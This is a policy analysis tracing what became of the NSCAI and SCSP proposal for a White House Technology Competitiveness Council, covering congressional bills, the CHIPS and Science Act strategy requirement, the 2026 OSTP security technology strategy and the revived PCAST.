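In May 2024, SCSP's *Vision for Competitiveness* again recommended the council, the OCA and USATF, though only in a paragraph and a footnote. The paper takes its structure from NSC-68, the 1950 paper that set out American strategy towards the Soviet Union, and repeats NSCAI's comparison with the founding of the NSC. It allows the OCA to be in either the White House or a federally funded research center. In 2022, SCSP had wanted the office outside the White House to keep politics and urgent business away from the analysts.

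By January 2025 the design had shrunk to the council alone. In SCSP's *Future Tech Transition*, a five-page memo that SCSP also published online as a *Memorandum for President Trump on the Future Tech Transition*, the council is the first recommendation, with a deadline of 100 days from the start of the new administration. It would have four tasks:

- forecast technology, compare the United States with its rivals and test American assumptions from an opponent's point of view;
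- write and carry out a national technology strategy;
- set priorities for government research spending, together with industry and universities;
- coordinate the agencies.

The memo does not mention the OCA or USATF, so the council would do its own forecasting. SCSP didn't explain the change. It may have wanted a short list that a president could act on quickly, since USATF, unlike a council, would have needed an act of Congress. But the change removes the part of the design that earned the council much of its high rating, and SCSP said in 2022 that the council would not be sufficient on its own.

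SCSP also changed the membership. NSCAI's draft order put cabinet secretaries and other senior officials on the council, and outside experts on a separate advisory committee. In SCSP's memo, the council consists of "experts from government, industry, and academia", with no chair named. Experts from companies and universities would know more about technology than most cabinet secretaries, but they couldn't commit a department to anything. The council could end up like PCAST, which SCSP excluded from its comparison because it had no means of action. Conflicts of interest would also be a bigger problem, because people from industry would be members and not just advisers.

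In July 2025 SCSP (2025) welcomed the White House's AI Action Plan as "a critical step" and said its main aims broadly matched SCSP's own vision. But AI is only one of the six areas that SCSP wanted a national technology strategy to cover, so even a very good AI plan would leave most of the council's intended work undone.

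## What have Congress and the White House done with the proposal?

Congress has not created the Technology Competitiveness Council, and neither President Biden nor President Trump set one up by executive order. But members of Congress copied the draft order of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) into a bill almost word for word. In 2022 Congress gave the council's main task, writing a strategy, to the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The White House has since done several things that resemble parts of the proposal, but there is no sign that it got the ideas from NSCAI or the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP).

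### A bill for the council

The first attempt to create the council was an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill in September 2021, six months after NSCAI's final report. Congress passes a defense bill every year, so members often attach proposals that would be unlikely to pass alone. The amendment did not lead to a council.

Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, introduced a separate bill, *H. R. 8027* (2022), on June 13, 2022. Its cosponsors were Republican Scott Franklin of Florida and Democrats Conor Lamb of Pennsylvania and Salud Carbajal of California. The bill would have added the council to the 1976 law that created OSTP.

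The bill lists the same council members as NSCAI's draft order, the same five functions and the same nine elements of the strategy. The elements differ only in trivial wording, such as "research and development" for "R&D". As in the draft order, the first strategy would have been due within a year, and the council would have sent it to the president, not to Congress.

The bill leaves out the draft order's advisory committee of outside experts and the general right of members to send a senior official in their place. It also leaves out the clauses that barred interference with existing lines of authority and protected departments' legal powers and the budget role of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The bill would have required agency heads to give the chair any information requested, without the draft order's qualification "as appropriate".

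These changes would have made the council slightly stronger on paper. But removing a limit on it would not have given it a new power, and no clause in the bill let it give orders to a department or change a department's budget request.

Courtney Albon of the defense news site C4ISRNET described the bill as a response to NSCAI's final report. Bacon's staff also credited the commission in a summary of the bill, according to Ripon Advance's *Bacon sponsors bill establishing Executive Branch-level tech council*. Neither article mentions SCSP, which was eight months old and had not yet published its first large report. SCSP's staff included people who had led NSCAI, and they may have spoken to Bacon's office. But the text had been public since March 2021, so anyone could have copied it.

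The bill went to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker entry, *To establish within the Executive Office of the President a Technology Competitiveness* (2022), lists no action other than the bill's introduction. A year earlier, the committee's chair, Eddie Bernice Johnson, and its senior Republican, Frank Lucas, had cosponsored a bill that assigned a national science and technology strategy to OSTP. They already had their own proposal for much the same problem, though this doesn't prove that they opposed Bacon's bill.

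Bacon tried again at the end of June with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-54* (2022), which would have attached the same text to the defense bill, including a drafting slip that calls the new body the "National Technology Council" in one place. Members had submitted more than 1,000 amendments, and the House Rules Committee usually lets fewer than half reach the floor, according to the Association of Defense Communities' *House NDAA Amendments Face Rules Committee Scrutiny* (2022). This attempt did not lead to a council either.

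### Bills for the analytic office

Congress considered the Office of Global Competition Analysis (OCA) separately. The Senate bill, S. 4368, was already pending when SCSP published its September 2022 report, and a House bill, H.R. 9129, followed on October 4. AIP's *American Technology Leadership Act of 2022* (2022) again lists only the bill's introduction. Senators Michael Bennet, Mark Warner and Todd Young proposed the office again in June 2023 in the Global Technology Leadership Act. In a post supporting a bill for the office, Warner, a Virginia Democrat, argued that the country "must invest in identifying and pursuing critical science and tech".

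SCSP endorsed the office in November 2022, after both of that year's bills, so Congress can't have gotten the idea from that endorsement. SCSP seems to have taken a proposal that senators had already made and paired it with the council. The two proposals never depended on each other in Congress. Bacon's bill, like NSCAI's draft order, had no analytic office.

### The strategy requirement that became law

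Congress passed a requirement for a strategy in the CHIPS and Science Act, which became law on August 9, 2022, eight weeks after Bacon introduced the council bill. Most coverage of the act was about chip factories and research money. Matt Hourihan (2022), in *CHIPS and Science Highlights*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, pointed out that it also required OSTP to produce three strategy documents:

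- a review of American science and technology every four years, with the first due at the end of 2023;
- a national science and technology strategy, due a year after each review;
- a strategy and report to support the president's national security strategy.

Hourihan called this "perhaps a bit overkill" and explained it as a compromise between the House, which wanted the first two documents, and the Senate, which wanted the third. Albon reported that the Pentagon was also working on its own science and technology strategy in mid-2022. Having so many strategies partly supports NSCAI's argument that someone in the White House needed to be responsible for the whole field. But another strategy from a council would have helped only if it had replaced some of the others.

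The House requirement came from the bill that Johnson and Lucas had cosponsored. The House Science Committee complained in its report on the bill, *National Science and Technology Strategy Act of 2021* (2022), that more than a dozen agencies did research and development without a comprehensive strategy. NSCAI had made a similar complaint, but the committee did not think the remedy needed a new institution. The Congressional Budget Office expected OSTP to need seven more staff for the review and the strategy, at a cost of $4 million from 2022 to 2026. That is very little for a national strategy, which suggests that OSTP would mostly gather other people's analysis.

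The Senate requirement became section 10612 of the act, which is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* (2023). Within 90 days of each national security strategy, the president, acting through the director of OSTP, must send Congress a report and a strategy on national competitiveness in science and technology. The director must coordinate with the National Security Council (NSC), the National Science and Technology Council and the director of the National Economic Council.

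Parts of NSCAI's draft order are in the law. Section 10612 repeats the first element of the order's strategy almost word for word: an assessment of how well the government is preserving the US lead and keeping rivals from benefiting from advanced technology. It also nearly repeats the sixth element, on protective measures, and the half of the eighth on recruiting skilled people into federal service. The element on international partnerships is in section 10611, which requires the broader strategy, and the one on critical sectors is in section 10613, which requires the review every four years.

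This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Both NSCAI and Congress asked for a list of sectors "critical for the long-term resilience" of American innovation leadership "across design, manufacturing, supply chains, and markets". The version that the House committee approved in July 2021 had neither that phrase nor the one on partnerships, so someone added them during the following year. The drafters also changed the meaning of the sixth element, perhaps by accident. NSCAI wanted to protect "U.S. and allied leadership", whereas the law calls for policies to protect American leadership "and the allies of the United States".

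NSCAI's wording therefore clearly affected the law, but SCSP had little to do with the basic idea. The U.S. Senate passed a bill with a similar requirement, the *United States Innovation and Competition Act of 2021* (2021), in June 2021, and the House bill dates from the same month, while SCSP didn't launch until October. Its staff could have promoted NSCAI's phrases during the later negotiations, but there is no evidence that they did.

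Congress adopted NSCAI's language on a national technology strategy but did not create the council NSCAI had recommended. Section 10612 gave the strategy to OSTP, which the commission had thought too weak for the job, and gave OSTP no new authority over the departments. The OSTP director consults OMB, when the director thinks it necessary, to get the strategy's research priorities into agencies' budget requests. This power is much like the proposed council's power to "synchronize" budgets in consultation with OMB, and about as weak.

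The law is better than NSCAI's draft in one respect, because it requires OSTP to send its work to Congress and publish the report as far as security allows. Under the draft, the council could have kept its strategy within the White House. But the requirement in section 10612 ends in August 2027. The broader strategy and the review every four years are due to continue until August 2032, according to the U.S. Code.

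### How the 2026 strategy compares with NSCAI's nine elements

OSTP published the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) in August 2026. According to Sarah Willrich's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), it is the first White House document with that title since 1995. The White House presented it as the strategy that section 10612 requires to accompany the 2025 National Security Strategy. The 90-day deadline would have passed by the end of March 2026, so the document was more than four months late.

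| NSCAI's element | What the 2026 strategy contains | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How well the government is preserving the US lead | A claim that a research security memorandum from Trump's first term worked, but no wider assessment | Almost none |
| 2. Review of existing policy and long-range goals | Many current orders and programs, without an evaluation; goals without dates | Partial |
| 3. Technology trends and US standing against rivals | Short lists of trends, but no comparison of American and foreign industries | Weak |
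| 4. Sectors critical to long-term resilience | 14 technology areas, plus measures for supply chains and infrastructure | Mostly |
| 5. Domestic incentives, including for costly sectors | Prize competitions, flexible contracts, partnerships and deregulation, but no subsidies for particular costly industries | Partial |
| 6. Protective measures | Export controls, investment screening, research security and counterintelligence | Full |
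| 7. Research priorities and funding for gaps | Public money where companies have little reason to invest, especially in basic research, but no amounts | Mostly |
| 8. Talent | Education, apprenticeships, recruitment from abroad and several routes into federal service | Full |
| 9. International partnerships | Technology agreements with allies, joint work with Australia and the United Kingdom, and standards bodies | Mostly |

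The strategy sets out well what the government should do but is weak in assessing how the country is doing. The first and third elements, which it matches least well, both need a lot of analysis. This fits SCSP's argument that a strategy needs an analytic office to support it. But the gap could also arise because section 10612 assigns most of the assessments to the report rather than the strategy.

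The White House said it had met the requirement for a strategy, but didn't say it had met the requirement for a report. It quoted the law's heading, which begins "Strategy and report on the nation's economic security", with an ellipsis in place of "and report". OSTP may have sent Congress a separate report, so the omission doesn't show that it broke the law. Without the assessments, though, readers can't judge whether the strategy's priorities are the right ones.

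Congress also asked for specific objectives, tasks, metrics and milestones for each agency, "to the extent practicable". The strategy has many instructions of the form "agencies should", but no metrics or deadlines for particular agencies, so it will be difficult to tell in 2028 whether an agency has carried out its part.

The overlap with NSCAI's list is poor evidence of influence, because almost any technology strategy would cover research, talent and allies, and a security strategy would normally include export controls. The only traceable link is section 10612. Congress copied some of NSCAI's elements into the law, and OSTP then wrote the strategy to meet it.

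### A narrower strategy

NSCAI and SCSP wanted a strategy for the economy as well as for security, but the White House limited its strategy to military capabilities, homeland defense and resilience, and "other direct intersections with national security". The strategy's three battlefield priorities are undersea warfare, space, and AI and autonomy. The White House also left some technologies that are "relevant or even important to national security" off its list of critical technologies.

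The effect is clearest in energy, one of SCSP's six priority areas. The White House list includes advanced fission, fusion and nuclear power in space, but not batteries, where SCSP was most confident that China led. A battery industry matters for cars and the electricity grid, and less directly for the military, so a list drawn up for security could easily omit it. A broader national technology strategy would probably have included batteries.

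Under the strategy, OSTP and the NSC will coordinate "technology-specific strategies or plans" for the listed technologies, which should account for how competitors might respond. These plans sound like SCSP's Technology Action Plans, but governments have written plans for single technologies for decades. The White House did not adopt the more distinctive parts of SCSP's idea, such as a national mission manager with authority over agencies or a funding estimate that investors could use.

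The OSTP strategy is also in some tension with the 2025 National Security Strategy, which it is meant to support. OSTP wants to attract "top-tier global talent" in critical fields, whereas the National Security Strategy said that global talent "undercuts American workers", according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). NSCAI wanted the council to settle such disputes. The council might have settled this one, but both documents came from the same White House, and a council under the same president could have produced the same contradiction.

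### The offices that did the work instead

Biden relied on the existing offices. He created the post of deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology and, in 2021, put the director of OSTP in the cabinet. These changes were closer to SCSP's reform model than to its proposed council.

SCSP's January 2025 memo called for Trump to create the council within 100 days, but the deadline passed in April without one. In January, Trump had ordered an AI action plan. He gave the science adviser, the national security adviser and a new special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, David Sacks, 180 days to write it with the economic and domestic policy advisers and the director of OMB. All of them except Sacks would have sat on NSCAI's proposed council. A president could evidently bring these officials together to write a plan for one technology without a permanent body, but this doesn't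 show that they would keep working together afterwards.

OSTP led the work on the plan, which came out in July 2025. SCSP's approval of the plan shows that the two agreed on a good deal, but not that SCSP shaped it. Congress has also turned to AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the main frontier AI bills of late 2026 would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to control dangerous models, which is a different purpose from the council's.

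In July 2026 OSTP published a broader report on American research, *Science: A New Golden Age*. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *OSTP Report Outlines New Vision for the U.S. Research Enterprise* (2026) says OSTP presented it as a modern successor to Vannevar Bush's 1945 report, *Science, the Endless Frontier*. SCSP had proposed an "Endless Frontier 2.0" in 2022, but American science policy refers to Bush's report so often that the similarity is very weak evidence of SCSP's influence. OSTP plans to use its new report as a basis for agency guidance and new ways of funding research.

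Trump also brought back the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in January 2025, with up to 24 members. His order called for uniting "the brightest minds from academia, industry, and government", and SCSP's memo had proposed a council of experts from the same three groups. But earlier presidents had similar panels and the phrase is common, so the similarity may not reflect SCSP's influence. PCAST only gives advice, so it does not perform the proposed council's main functions.

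In March 2026 Trump named members including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (PC Gamer, *Trump appoints Nvidia's Jensen Huang, AMD's Lisa Su, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg*). Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, also have seats. Huang and Su have clear conflicts of interest, because their companies sell advanced chips and are subject to the export controls that a technology strategy would cover. The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025) ends the panel two years after the order, in January 2027, unless the president extends it, which gives the members named in March about ten months to advise him.
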